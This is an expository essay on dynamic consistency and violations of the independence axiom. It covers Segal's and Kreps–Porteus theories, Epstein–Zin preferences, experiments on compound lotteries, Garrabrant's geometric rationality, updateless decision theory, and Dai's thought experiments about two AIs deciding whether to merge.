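| Case | What the person wants | What is left to protect later | Premise that Bradley and Stefánsson drop |
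|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Fair chances for each person | The benefit of the fair toss | Consequentialism |
| Ellsberg | Known chances | Nothing, since the chances are now unknown | Reduction |
| Allais | To avoid risk or regret | Nothing, since she can still avoid both | Reduction |

Other theorists have tried to account for the Allais preferences by redescribing the outcomes, distinguishing "nothing, with regret" from "nothing, without regret". Baccelli and Mongin test this against detailed theories of regret. Many of these theories compare the two options ticket by ticket. Since the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option is taken, the possible regrets are identical in both choices, and these theories cannot explain why people choose differently.

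Disappointment works better as a redescription because it depends on what a gamble pays on average. Winning nothing is more disappointing when the average was $1.39 million than when it was $500,000. But disappointment involves comparing a result with the results on other tickets, which violates the principle that the redescription was meant to save. Baccelli and Mongin find redescription more promising for Ellsberg's case, provided that theorists also redescribe the uncertainty by separating the urn's contents from the draw.

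### Who owns the treat?

Bradley and Stefánsson mention another answer to Ben, which they credit to Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *The Value of Chance and the Satisfaction of Claims* (2019). Once the coin has landed heads, the treat belongs to Abby, and Ben no longer has a claim to it. Bradley and Stefánsson consider this compatible with their own explanation.

The two explanations can still have different implications. If the treat is Abby's, she may give it to Ben, but their mother may not take it from her to hold another draw. Ownership also explains why Abby herself would have a complaint if her mother tossed again. A worse spread of chances alone doesn't explain that. But it is unclear whether Abby owns anything after a secret toss that nobody promised to honor, even though the toss gave her a chance.

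The two views also differ when the coin is biased. If Abby wins a toss that gave her a three-quarters chance, a mother who wants the children's overall chances to be equal has a reason to draw again. On the ownership view, she first has to decide whether winning an unfair toss makes the treat Abby's. Ownership also cannot explain why she should have tossed a coin at all. That explanation requires the children's equal claims or the value of chances.

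### Redescribe the outcomes or drop separability?

The alternative is to describe outcomes only by who gets the treat, accept that the mother's preferences are non-separable, and let her follow Machina's rule. If every ending has the utility V(p), redescribing the outcomes leads to the same acts, because comparing endings after the toss is equivalent to comparing whole plans. But other utilities can produce the same ranking of plans and may lead her to toss again.

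Suppose that an ending is worth the square of the loser's overall chance. If a plan gives Ben a chance b, its expected value is

(1 − b)b² + b(1 − b)² = b(1 − b),

which is the product of the two children's chances. The best plan is one fair toss, worth 0.25. Tossing again only after heads gives Ben a three-quarters chance and is worth 0.1875.

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the mother gives Abby the treat, the loser had a 50% chance, so the ending is worth 0.25. If she tosses again, the ending is worth 0.5625 if Abby wins and 0.0625 if Ben wins, which averages 0.3125. A mother who looks only ahead therefore tosses again and abandons her best plan, while Machina's rule requires her to honor the first result.

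They disagree because tossing again after heads reduces Abby's overall chance, which makes the ending on tails worse, and only Machina's rule counts that loss. So describing outcomes more finely does not guarantee dynamic consistency when the description of one branch depends on what the mother would do in another. In this example, she honors the toss if the loser's chance has diminishing marginal value, because the average value of the endings with chances of one quarter and three quarters is then less than the value of an ending with a half chance.

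The approaches also differ in what they predict. With coarse outcomes, an observer can record who gets the treat and what the chances were, and test a rule for ranking them. Epstein and Segal's mixture symmetry, for instance, makes definite predictions about weighted coins. Without such a rule, dropping separability yields very few predictions. Unrestricted redescription predicts nothing, because an observer can always choose utilities for the finer outcomes after seeing what the mother does. Broome's restriction rules out some choices, but people who disagree about fairness will disagree about which ones. The hypothesis of diminishing value is easier to test, since it excludes a preference for a weighted coin between children with equal claims.

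Faria favors coarse outcomes and a richer model when people care about a property of an act as a whole, such as being free of risk. An even chance seems to be such a property, because the heads branch alone doesn't show it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would instead keep the expected utility formula and restrict the utilities, and notes that Richard Pettigrew has rewritten Buchak's theory in this form. Schwarz accepts that it may sometimes be more convenient to define utility only over material goods and change the formula.

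## Evaluating a lottery stage by stage

The mother can also answer the proof against her by rejecting reduction, the premise that only the overall probability of each outcome matters. Two procedures that give each child an even chance may then differ in value because their uncertainty resolves at different stages. This lets her keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Rejecting reduction works well for gambles over money, but it gives the mother less than she wants.

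### Folding back

In a two-stage lottery, chance first picks a second lottery, which then picks the final prize. Under compound independence, replacing one of the possible second lotteries with a better one improves the whole two-stage lottery. The ordinary independence axiom is similar, but it applies after reduction, which multiplies out the probabilities to give a one-stage lottery. Segal shows that compound independence alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries, and so is reduction alone. Together with continuity, the two imply expected utility.

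Someone who accepts compound independence can evaluate a two-stage lottery by folding back:

1. Replace each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that she finds exactly as good.
2. Value the one-stage lottery over sure amounts that remains.

*Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger 2010) restates Segal's theorem about this method. A person folds back using the same rule V at both stages if and only if she prefers more money to less and her preferences satisfy continuity, compound independence and time neutrality. Time neutrality means that if all the uncertainty resolves in a single stage, she doesn't care which one.

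An agent who folds back doesn't change her mind partway through a lottery. A higher certainty equivalent in one branch always raises the value of the whole lottery, whatever the other branches hold, so the option she likes best on reaching a node is also the one her best plan prescribes.

### An Allais chooser who keeps to her plan

Dillenberger uses a version of the Allais problem from Kahneman and Tversky. Subjects choose between A, 3,000 for certain, and B, an 80 percent chance of 4,000. They also choose between C, a 25 percent chance of 3,000, and D, a 20 percent chance of 4,000. Of 95 subjects, 80 percent preferred A to B and 65 percent preferred D to C. More than half chose both A and D, which violates independence, because C is equivalent to a 25 percent chance of getting A, and D to a 25 percent chance of getting B.

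Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion can produce this pattern. A gamble's value v is a weighted average of its prizes, in which results below v get extra weight. Suppose that a woman gives them double weight. A chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, is then worth

v = px / [p + 2(1 − p)].

By this formula B is worth 2,667, C is worth 429 and D is worth 444, so she chooses A and D.

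Now suppose she has a 25 percent chance of reaching a choice between A and B, and otherwise gets nothing.

| Plan | Value with reduction | Value by folding back |
|---|---|---|
| Take the certain 3,000 | 429 | 429 |
| Take the gamble on 4,000 | 444 | 381 |

If she multiplies out the probabilities, she plans to gamble. But if she reaches the choice, she prefers 3,000 to a gamble worth 2,667 and abandons her plan. If she folds back, she replaces the gamble with 2,667 from the start. A 25 percent chance of 2,667 is worth only 381, so she plans to take the 3,000 and does so. Yet if someone offers her C or D as a single draw, she still chooses D.

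The drawback is that she values a 20 percent chance of 4,000 at 444 when it is settled in one draw, but at 381 when it is settled in two. Dillenberger calls this difference of 63 the gradual resolution premium. She would pay up to that much to avoid learning halfway whether she could still win, even if she had no decision to make.

Dillenberger proves that the preference for a single draw is closely tied to the Allais pattern. Among people who fold back using the same rule at every stage, those who always prefer a single draw are exactly those who satisfy negative certainty independence. This condition says that if you prefer a gamble to a sure amount, you still do after both are mixed with the same third lottery. It permits the common choice of A and D but rules out choosing B and C. In an experiment by John Conlisk that Dillenberger cites, 119 of 236 subjects violated expected utility,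 and only 16 of those 119 chose B and C.

For people who satisfy the condition, getting full information before they act is also always at least as good as getting partial information. They have no reason to refuse full information, though they may refuse partial information.

The premium can become very large. The woman in the example is indifferent to an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, because the loss counts double. If she takes 100 such gambles and learns each result as it comes, folding back makes the series worth nothing to her. If she learns only the total, it is worth about $4,600. Dillenberger shows that, for a broad class of preferences, splitting any lottery into enough stages can bring its value arbitrarily close to that of the worst prize.

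Some investors behave a little like this. Dillenberger describes an experiment by Bellemare and colleagues in which subjects committed a fixed amount to a gamble for three periods. Those who knew they would hear the result of every draw invested less on average than those who would hear only the final yield. Folding back may explain this behavior, but that does not make it wise. A person who would refuse $4,600 worth of gambles because of how often she will hear about them has a reason to change how she evaluates them, or at least to avoid hearing the interim results.

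### Early news and late news

Folding back is also common in economic models of saving and investment, where people consume while they wait for uncertainty to resolve. David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced the standard version in 1978. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

Vₜ = W(cₜ, Eₜ[Vₜ₊₁]).

Here cₜ is consumption in period t, Vₜ is the value of consumption from period t onward, and Eₜ[Vₜ₊₁] is the expected value of what follows, given what the person knows in period t. The function W combines cₜ with Eₜ[Vₜ₊₁] and increases in both. If W is linear in its second argument, the formula reduces to expected utility. If W curves upward in that argument, the person prefers to learn their future consumption early, and if it curves downward, they prefer to learn it late.

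Halevy (2007) explains in *Ellsberg Revisited* that Kreps and Porteus give up different axioms from Segal. Both theories keep compound independence and drop reduction. Kreps and Porteus also drop time neutrality but keep ordinary independence within each stage, while Segal keeps time neutrality but drops that independence.

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed the most widely used special case in 1989, and Philippe Weil published a similar one in 1990. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, give a version that is equivalent to

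Jₜ = [cₜ^(−δ₁) + β mₜ^(−δ₁)]^(−1/δ₁), where mₜ = (Eₜ[Jₜ₊₁^(−δ₂)])^(−1/δ₂).

- Jₜ is the value of everything from period t onward, expressed in units of consumption. In the last period it equals consumption.
- mₜ is the certainty equivalent of next period's value.
- β is the discount factor, which is at most 1.
- δ₁ measures reluctance to shift consumption between periods. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, a standard measure of willingness to do so, is 1/(1 + δ₁).
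- δ₂ measures reluctance to take risks. Relative risk aversion is 1 + δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must exceed −1, and the formula takes a logarithmic form when either is zero. If δ₁ and δ₂ are equal, the person maximizes expected utility. She prefers early news if δ₂ is greater than δ₁ and late news if it is smaller.

For example, let β = 1, δ₁ = −½ and δ₂ = 1. A man will consume 1 unit this year and either 1 or 4 units next year, with equal probability. If he finds out next year, the certainty equivalent of next year's consumption is 1.6, and the two years together are worth (1 + √1.6)² = 5.13. If he finds out at the start of this year, the two years are worth either 4 or 9, and the certainty equivalent of that gamble is 5.54. He would therefore give up about 7 percent of his consumption in both years to find out sooner, even though he can't act on the information.

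Wanting news early is different from wanting it all at once. Dillenberger imagines an anxious student who wants to know her exam grade as soon as possible, but would rather wait for the overall grade than hear her grade for each question separately.

The preference for early news can be implausibly strong. Kubler and colleagues cite a calculation by Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki that consumers in one prominent model of asset prices would give up about 30 percent of their lifetime consumption to have all risk resolved early. They also cite an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer in which roughly 40 percent of subjects were indifferent to timing. Across subjects, the premiums predicted by the Epstein–Zin formula were negatively correlated with those Meissner and Pfeiffer measured.

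### Can an investor have all three?

Kubler and colleagues consider three properties that economists want in a model of saving: time consistency (their term for dynamic consistency), indifference to when risk resolves, and separate parameters for attitudes to time and to risk. Standard models cannot have all three in every decision problem. In the Kreps–Porteus model, for instance, indifference to when risk resolves implies expected utility, which does not separate the two attitudes.

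An older model by Selden and Stux gives up time consistency instead. It replaces the risky consumption at each future date with its certainty equivalent, calculated today, and adds up the discounted utilities of these amounts. The certainty equivalents depend only on the overall probabilities for each date, so a plan's value doesn't depend on when a person learns the outcomes. But if she recalculates the certainty equivalents later, she may want to change her plan.

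Kubler and colleagues show when an investor under the Selden–Stux model will stick to her plan. In each period she decides how much to consume and how to invest the rest, and her attitudes to time and risk take the same power form as in the Epstein–Zin formula. Her choices are time consistent if and only if, at each date, the certainty-equivalent return on her best portfolio is the same whatever has happened before. This holds, for example, if the possible returns and their probabilities at a given date never depend on earlier results. She then saves the same fraction of her wealth whether she has been lucky or not, and has no reason to revise her plan. An Epstein–Zin investor with the same parameters makes the same choices.

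If the condition fails, a sophisticated investor does worse than a resolute one by the standards of the first period. Kubler and colleagues estimate the loss using a published model of returns and a relative risk aversion of 10. The loss is about 1 percent of consumption when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is between 0.5 and 0.75, smaller when the elasticity is lower, and about 4 percent when the elasticity is 1.5.

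So an investor may have all three properties in the problems she faces without having them in general. This helps economists who model saving, but it doesn't justify the underlying preferences. The Selden–Stux investor keeps to her plan because her circumstances never give her a reason to depart from it, whereas the mother has such a reason once her coin lands.

### The mother folds back

For the mother, the two outright gifts are equally good, and each scores 0.5 by the geometric rule. Suppose she tosses a coin, planning to give the treat to Abby after heads and to Ben after tails, but can still choose either child after the toss. Because the two gifts are equally good, by compound independence she can replace the gift to Ben with a gift to Abby without changing the value of the whole. Abby then gets the treat whichever way the coin lands, which is worth 0.5. A toss that the mother can reconsider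 is therefore no better than giving the treat away at once.

A coin toss whose result is final can still be worth 0.625 to the mother. She might leave the treat with a babysitter, who tosses a coin out of her sight and gives the treat to the winner. The mother then faces a one-stage lottery, and compound independence alone does not restrict how she values it.

But this combination violates time neutrality. She values the toss at 0.5 if all the uncertainty resolves in the first stage and at 0.625 if it all resolves in the second. In Segal's theory with both axioms, even the babysitter's toss is worth only 0.5. The Kreps–Porteus theory does not help either, because ordinary independence within a stage makes a toss between two equally good gifts exactly as good as either gift. The mother has to give up both time neutrality and ordinary independence within a stage, while each theory keeps one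 of them.

| | Compound independence | Time neutrality | Independence within a stage | Toss that ends the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segal | Kept | Kept | Dropped | 0.5 |
| Kreps and Porteus | Kept | Dropped | Kept | 0.5 |
| The mother | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | 0.625 |

If she gives up both, she no longer risks tossing forever. Suppose she can toss up to ten times and reconsider after each toss. After the tenth, she must give the treat to one of the children, so that toss is worth 0.5. The ninth is then worth 0.5 too, and so on back to the first. When Ben asks for another toss, she can reply that it would be no improvement, but she also had no reason to make the first toss.

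She also can't tell Ben that he had his chance, because she still accepts consequentialism, under which his past chance doesn't matter. If the babysitter arrives after Abby has won and offers to toss a coin for the treat, the mother should accept, since 0.625 is more than 0.5. Ben gets his second toss, and his mother remains dynamically consistent, because she would have planned from the start to accept such an offer.

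In these cases, the mother who folds back acts just like a sophisticated chooser. Both would pay for a toss they couldn't overrule, and they differ only in how they judge the plan to toss once and honor the result. The sophisticated mother considers this plan the best and regrets that she won't carry it out, while the mother who folds back values it at 0.5 and so has nothing to regret. She achieves consistency by assigning a lower value to the plan that most people would want her to follow.

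It is also unclear what ends a stage. Compound independence applies even if nobody has a decision to make between the stages. Suppose a machine tosses the coin, shows the result, and releases the treat to the winner a minute later. If that minute separates two stages, the toss is worth 0.5. If the machine instead showed the result by releasing the treat, the toss would be worth 0.625. Yet the delay hardly seems to make the procedure less fair. The mother could avoid this result by counting only moments of choice as the ends of stages, but she would then need to explain why her power to overrule the coin makes the toss worth less even when she is certain not to use it.

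Giving up reduction therefore helps the Allais chooser much more than it helps the mother. The Allais chooser keeps her characteristic choices between single draws, but she has to care about how uncertainty resolves. This fits Bradley and Stefánsson's view that reduction is the premise she should drop. The mother keeps her preference only for tosses she cannot revisit, and she loses the ordinary practice of tossing a coin and standing by the result.

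### A coin before or after the draw

A similar distinction between early and late tosses appears in work on unknown probabilities. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a woman would rather bet on a fair coin than on either color. In 1961 Howard Raiffa suggested that she could toss a coin to decide which color to bet on. She would then have an even chance of winning whatever the color of the ball drawn, so she seems to have no reason to avoid the urn.

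Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, replies that the order of the coin toss and the draw matters. If the coin lands before the draw, she is left with a bet on one color, whose odds are still unknown. If it lands after the draw, she has an even chance of winning whichever ball was drawn, so the unknown odds no longer affect her.

Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey (2016), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, show that dynamic consistency makes people indifferent to randomizing before the uncertainty resolves, but that those who dislike unknown probabilities may still strictly prefer some randomizing afterwards. Likewise, for the mother who folds back, an early coin toss adds nothing but a toss at the end may add something. However, the late toss protects people who dislike unknown probabilities from those probabilities, whereas the mother knows all the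 odds and wants the toss for the children's sake.

Saito also reports an experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler that measured attitudes to early and late tosses. Of the 35 subjects who strictly preferred the late toss, 17 were indifferent to the early one, as dynamic consistency requires. The other 18 either liked or disliked it. Of the 14 who were indifferent to the late toss, 12 were also indifferent to the early one.

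### Do people multiply out the probabilities?

Halevy tested reduction directly with 142 students, who bet on the color of a ball from each of four urns. Each urn held ten balls, which could be red or black:

- Urn 1 had five of each color.
- Urn 2 had an unknown mixture.
- Urn 3 had between zero and ten red balls, and a draw from eleven numbered tickets determined how many.
- Urn 4 had either ten red balls or ten black ones, with equal probability.

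A correct bet paid 2 Canadian dollars to 104 of the students and 20 dollars to the other 38. Before any draws, the students stated the lowest price they would accept for each bet, under a procedure designed to reward honest answers. Urns 1, 3 and 4 each give an overall one-half chance of winning, so a student who reduces compound lotteries should price these three bets equally.

Only 23 of the 142 students satisfied reduction. Of these, 22 also gave urn 2 the same price as urn 1, which means that they did not mind unknown probabilities. Only 6 of the other 119 priced the two urns equally. The test is strict, since a student who misstates one price by a few cents counts as violating reduction, but careless pricing alone would not produce such a close connection between reduction and indifference to unknown probabilities.

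The students who violated reduction did so in different ways. Segal's theory predicts equal prices for urns 1 and 4, where all the uncertainty resolves in one stage, and a different price for urn 3. Halevy found this pattern and, about equally often, another in which the price falls as more of the uncertainty moves to the first stage. A recursive theory with expected utility at each stage, like that of Kreps and Porteus, can describe the second pattern.

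Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, recruited 209 students in France, of whom 124 attended an elite engineering school. In one of their two studies, 94 students chose between various sure amounts and bets that paid €50 or nothing. These choices gave the following average certainty equivalents:

| Type of bet | Chance of 1/12 | Chance of 1/2 | Chance of 11/12 |
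|---|---|---|---|
| A single draw | €9.91 | €22.65 | €37.74 |
| Two stages, with everything settled in the first | €9.85 | €22.17 | €36.30 |
| Two stages, with uncertainty in both | €9.25 | €20.72 | €34.72 |

The students valued the two-stage bets €1.27 less on average than single draws with the same odds, and the gap grew with the chance of winning. But when the first stage resolved all the uncertainty, the average gap was only €0.66 and not statistically significant. The results reject reduction but are compatible with time neutrality.

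Abdellaoui and colleagues found a much weaker link than Halevy did between reducing compound lotteries and being neutral toward unknown probabilities. In their other study, with 115 students, most of those who were neutral did not reduce compound lotteries. Almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were not neutral, and all of these were engineers. So a dislike of unknown probabilities need not come from difficulty multiplying known ones.

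This evidence supports a theory of behavior that drops reduction, and gives some support to Segal's version. It is less favorable to the mother, who must drop time neutrality as well. However, the students in both experiments were betting for themselves, and they may feel differently about a coin that decides between two other people.

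## Geometric agents and updateless commitment

The mother's geometric rule is a special case of Garrabrant's theory of geometric rationality. He answers the charge of inconsistency by arguing that an agent need not stop caring about possibilities when it learns that they didn't happen.

Take a set of utility functions with values between 0 and 1, and give each function uᵢ a weight wᵢ, so that the weights add up to 1. An agent is geometrically rational if, for some such functions and weights, it finds lottery M at least as good as lottery L exactly when

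∏ᵢ (E_M[uᵢ])^wᵢ ≥ ∏ᵢ (E_L[uᵢ])^wᵢ,

where E_M[uᵢ] is the expected utility of M according to uᵢ. The agent averages over chance events in the ordinary way, then takes a geometric mean over the utility functions. With only one function, it is an expected utility maximizer. With several, it may strictly prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes, as the mother does. The functions can belong to different people or to the competing aims of one person.

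### Atlanta, Boston or California

Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to buy a house and spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob also has an 80 percent chance of a job in California. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They will move there if he gets the job, and they want to decide now where to live if he doesn't.

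Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit his description:

| City | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| California | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

If the two count equally, Boston beats Atlanta, but the ranking reverses when each is only a fallback:

| Policy | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
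| California, else Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.218 |
| California, else Boston | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.184 |

This violates independence. With these utilities, any chance of California above one in twelve is enough to cause the violation.

The example doesn't let the couple randomize, though a geometric couple would want to. When they have only the two cities to choose from, flipping a weighted coin that sends them to Atlanta five times in twelve scores 0.141, more than either city. Allowing coins doesn't remove the violation, because with an 80 percent chance of California, their best fallback is Atlanta for certain.

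Suppose the job falls through, and someone offers to let them move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. If they accept, they will have paid for "California, else Boston", which they turned down when it was free. Garrabrant replies that they don't want to switch. They would pay the penny if California had never been possible. As things are, Bob does so well in the worlds where he gets the job that he can accept losing in this one, and the couple act on a policy that covers both kinds of world.

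Bob is now in Ben's position, or a worse one, since he has lost the job and then the city too.

### The lost branch as a shift in the zero point

Let α be the chance that Bob had of getting the job, and let qᵢ be the utility that person i would have had in California. After the job falls through, the couple rank what remains by

∏ᵢ ((1 − α)uᵢ + αqᵢ).

This extends Epstein and Segal's two-person formula to any number of people. Each person again gets a credit of kqᵢ for the lost branch, where k = α/(1 − α). If α is 0.8, k is 4, so Bob gets a credit of 4 and Alice gets 0.8. Atlanta then scores 4.2 × 1.3 = 5.46 and Boston scores 4.6 × 1.0 = 4.6.

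The credits in effect lower each person's zero point, which matters because whether the product rises or falls depends on the proportional change in each person's utility. Measured from the original zero points, going to Atlanta instead of Boston cuts Bob's utility by two thirds and multiplies Alice's by 2.5, so the product falls. Measured from the new ones, Bob's utility falls by about 9 percent and Alice's rises by 30 percent, so the product rises.

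If California was almost certain, the credits are so large that the ranking approaches a weighted sum, in which person i's utility has weight 1/qᵢ. Alice's utility then counts five times as much as Bob's. Someone who first met the couple at that point might conclude that they had always favored Alice. Border and Segal found the same effect for Machina's rule after unlikely events.

### Choosing the policy before the situation

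Garrabrant calls the couple "updateless", a term from Wei Dai's work. In each situation, an updateless agent follows the policy it would have judged best before knowing which situation it would face.

The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. A being that is good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads and you consider only what can still happen, you keep your $100.

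Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) recommends paying. An agent that starts with $100 and has a policy of paying ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050 if the prediction is reliable. An agent that refuses has $100 either way. Even with a poor predictor, paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance of a favorable prediction by more than one percentage point.

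Dai treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The program has a list of possible worlds. For each possible output, it works out how those worlds would unfold if it returned that output for this input, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility at the original probabilities. It never sets the probability of any world to zero. Worlds that the output can't affect make no difference to the choice.

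Such an agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, it predicts the colors of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls. The best policy after a red ball is to assign a 4/9 probability to the next being red, as a Bayesian would.

Dai also allows the utility function to apply to the whole list of world histories at once. If the value of what happens in one world doesn't depend on the others, this function reduces to a probability-weighted sum of separate utilities for each world. Otherwise, the agent has non-separable preferences, as Alice and Bob do.

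In a later version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E)U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f. It finds the best mapping, f\*, and then answers any input X with f\*(X). The mother's coin shows why this order can matter. Giving the treat to Abby on heads and Ben on tails is as good as the reverse. If she worked out the two cases separately, she might expect to favor Ben on tails when thinking about heads, and expect to favor Ben on heads when thinking about tails. She would then give the treat to Abby both times.

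Garrabrant thinks individuals can also treat their own competing aims this way, and another of his examples shows what a geometric agent loses by updating. Someone gives a weight of two thirds to saving the world and one third to playing video games. They will face one of five equally likely situations, and an hour of work is twice as useful in the second as in the first, three times as useful in the third, and so on. If they apply the geometric rule only after learning which situation they are in, they always work two thirds of the time. The best policy is to play all the time in the first two situations and work all the time in the other three. It produces 20 percent more expected good and 20 percent more time for games than updating does.

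A person who maximized a weighted sum of the two aims, with suitable fixed weights, would adopt the same policy without having to be updateless. The example therefore shows that geometric agents should evaluate whole policies, but it does not show that anyone should be a geometric agent.

### A fallback that nobody planned

Up to this point, the couple could be resolute choosers in McClennen's sense. Garrabrant goes further, with a case in which they get the job and decide to move without thinking about a fallback. Overnight, all the money for saving the world disappears and the employer withdraws the offer. They compare Atlanta and Boston only after this happens. Garrabrant suggests that they could still go to Atlanta, following the policy they would have chosen if they had thought about it in advance.

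A resolute chooser has no earlier plan to follow here. Machina's rule still gives an answer, because it depends on the branch that did not occur, not on a prior plan. The rule differs from updateless choice when what happens in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

| | Couple who chose a fallback | Couple who never considered one | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
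| Resolute choice | Atlanta | No plan to follow | Pays if she had planned to |
| Machina's rule | Atlanta | Atlanta | Keeps the $100 |
| Updateless choice | Atlanta | Atlanta | Pays |

Machina's rule treats the lost branch as fixed. For someone who maximizes expected money, the $10,000 is then the same whether or not she pays, so she refuses. The updateless agent takes into account that a policy of refusing would have lost her the $10,000. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes two departures from standard theory. The agent no longer requires its choice to be best at every node, and it counts consequences that its choice does not cause. The couple need only the first departure, since no one is predicting what they will do.

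The policy is harder to justify for people who never planned anything. Bob could accept that a promise binds him and still object that he made none. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents updateless choice as something like cooperating with your past self, which raises Gauthier's worry that nobody owes an earlier self such loyalty. The couple have a better reason than loyalty to a past self, because Bob would be giving up Boston for Alice, who still exists.

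In the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Dai offers another test, which an agent passes if it would keep its decision theory even when it could rewrite itself to follow any other. A sophisticated chooser fails because, before the coin toss, it would rewrite itself to pay on heads. This distinguishes updateless choice from sophisticated choice, which is dynamically consistent in the ordinary sense. But the test relies on the agent's opinion before the toss, and Seidenfeld and McClennen disagreed about whether that opinion should still count afterwards.

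### Does updatelessness conflict with utility theory?

In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), Garrabrant writes that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". He concludes that the discovery of updatelessness should have shown that all of utility theory is wrong.

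He is right about Hammond's argument from decision trees, which relies on ignoring the branches that did not occur. But the independence axiom also applies to a single choice made before any observation, and an updateless agent can satisfy it there. As a reader of *On The Independence Axiom* points out, the agent in a counterfactual mugging still maximizes a numerical utility function, only over policies instead of acts. Alice and Bob don't maximize one, because they prefer tossing a weighted coin to choosing either city outright. Being updateless makes their preferences consistent over time, but it doesn't explain why they should have those preferences.

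Dai recalls in the same discussion that the two subjects share an origin. He argued earlier in 2009 that uncertainty about one's own place in the world does not satisfy independence, and he wrote up the updateless theory two months later, partly in response. He kept expected utility as a placeholder method for handling uncertainty about mathematics, and says the problem is still open as far as he knows.

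*On The Independence Axiom* gives its own example of a defensible violation of independence, a gambler who maximizes the long-run growth rate of her wealth. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to the essay's defense of resolute choice with Gustafsson's dilemma, that a resolute chooser must either act against her preferences or change them. The essay's answer is that the gambler does neither, because her preference concerns her whole trajectory and stays the same throughout. The couple could give the same answer, but the gambler is a weaker example. When her wealth grows or shrinks by proportions, maximizing expected log wealth leads to the same bets and satisfies independence. The essay's author replies that the two methods can lead to different bets when gains and losses simply add up, but readers disputed whether this violates independence.

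### Three objections to the couple

Some readers of Garrabrant's essay thought Alice and Bob could have what they want without giving up independence. One proposed including the job offer in the couple's utility function, so that "Atlanta after no offer" and "Atlanta after an offer" are different outcomes. The couple can then rank Atlanta above Boston whenever there is no offer.

That reproduces their choice at 80 percent, but it would also send them to Atlanta if the chance had been one in a hundred, where the geometric rule favors Boston. Matching the rule would require including the offer's probability in the outcomes. This is the redescription strategy again, and its usual weakness is that it can fit any preference.

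Another reader objected that the couple could do better by agreeing in advance to go to Boston if California falls through, with Bob compensating Alice. If he can transfer utility to her one for one and gives her 0.35, he has 0.25 and she has 0.55, so both are better off than in Atlanta. Garrabrant concedes that people who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximize the total and then share it out, which satisfies independence. He chose a decision as large as where to spend the rest of their lives because compensation is less likely to work there. So his case depends on Bob being unable to compensate Alice, just as the mother's depends on a treat that she can't divide.

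The same critic denied that a couple has preferences at all, arguing that Alice and Bob have only a decision procedure, which may be useful without being rational. The critic also argued that Harsanyi proved that only a utilitarian rule deserves to count as a group's preferences. Garrabrant asked why Bob can have preferences if the couple cannot, since Bob also has competing aims.

The objection is weaker than it seems. If the couple have only a procedure, an axiom about rational preferences doesn't apply to them, so they can't be violating it. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that the group's ranking satisfies independence. The objection does fairly apply to the name "geometric rationality", which may suggest that every rational individual should follow the rule. An agreement between spouses doesn't support that claim.

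### Two machines that would not merge

Dai had already come across the couple's problem in a different setting. In *trade or merge?* (2008), he compared AIs to companies, which can cooperate by trading or merging. Two AIs might merge by building a third and giving it their resources. He first suggested that the new AI should maximize a weighted sum of the original AIs' utility functions.

Two months later, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, gave an example where they would refuse. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its favorite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail if they fought a destructive war or took half the universe each. An AI that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even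 if the difference was tiny, so the AI with the less likely goal would not agree to merge. It would accept a successor that gave each goal close to an even chance, but that successor would have to prefer the even chance to pursuing either goal for certain, which independence forbids.

The geometric rule produces such a successor. If the merged AI is sure to achieve whichever goal it chooses, giving each goal an even chance scores ½ × ½ = ¼, while choosing one goal outright scores 1 × 0 = 0.

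A reader of Garrabrant's essay suggested a simpler solution, in which the AIs toss a coin they both trust and then build a successor devoted to the winner's goal. The successor satisfies independence. The agreement to build it violates independence if we treat the pair as one agent, but perhaps we don't need to treat them that way. As with the mother's babysitter, nobody who could reconsider is left in charge. The odds don't have to be even, since an AI that would probably lose a war has reason to accept a less than even chance of winning the toss.

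Dai's other example involves no conflict between goals. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and each try costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 percent confident in a different guess. Alone, each would try its guess, because the expected value of 2.7 is more than 2. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance, for an expected value of only 1.35, so it would leave the safe alone. The AIs foresee this and therefore stay separate.

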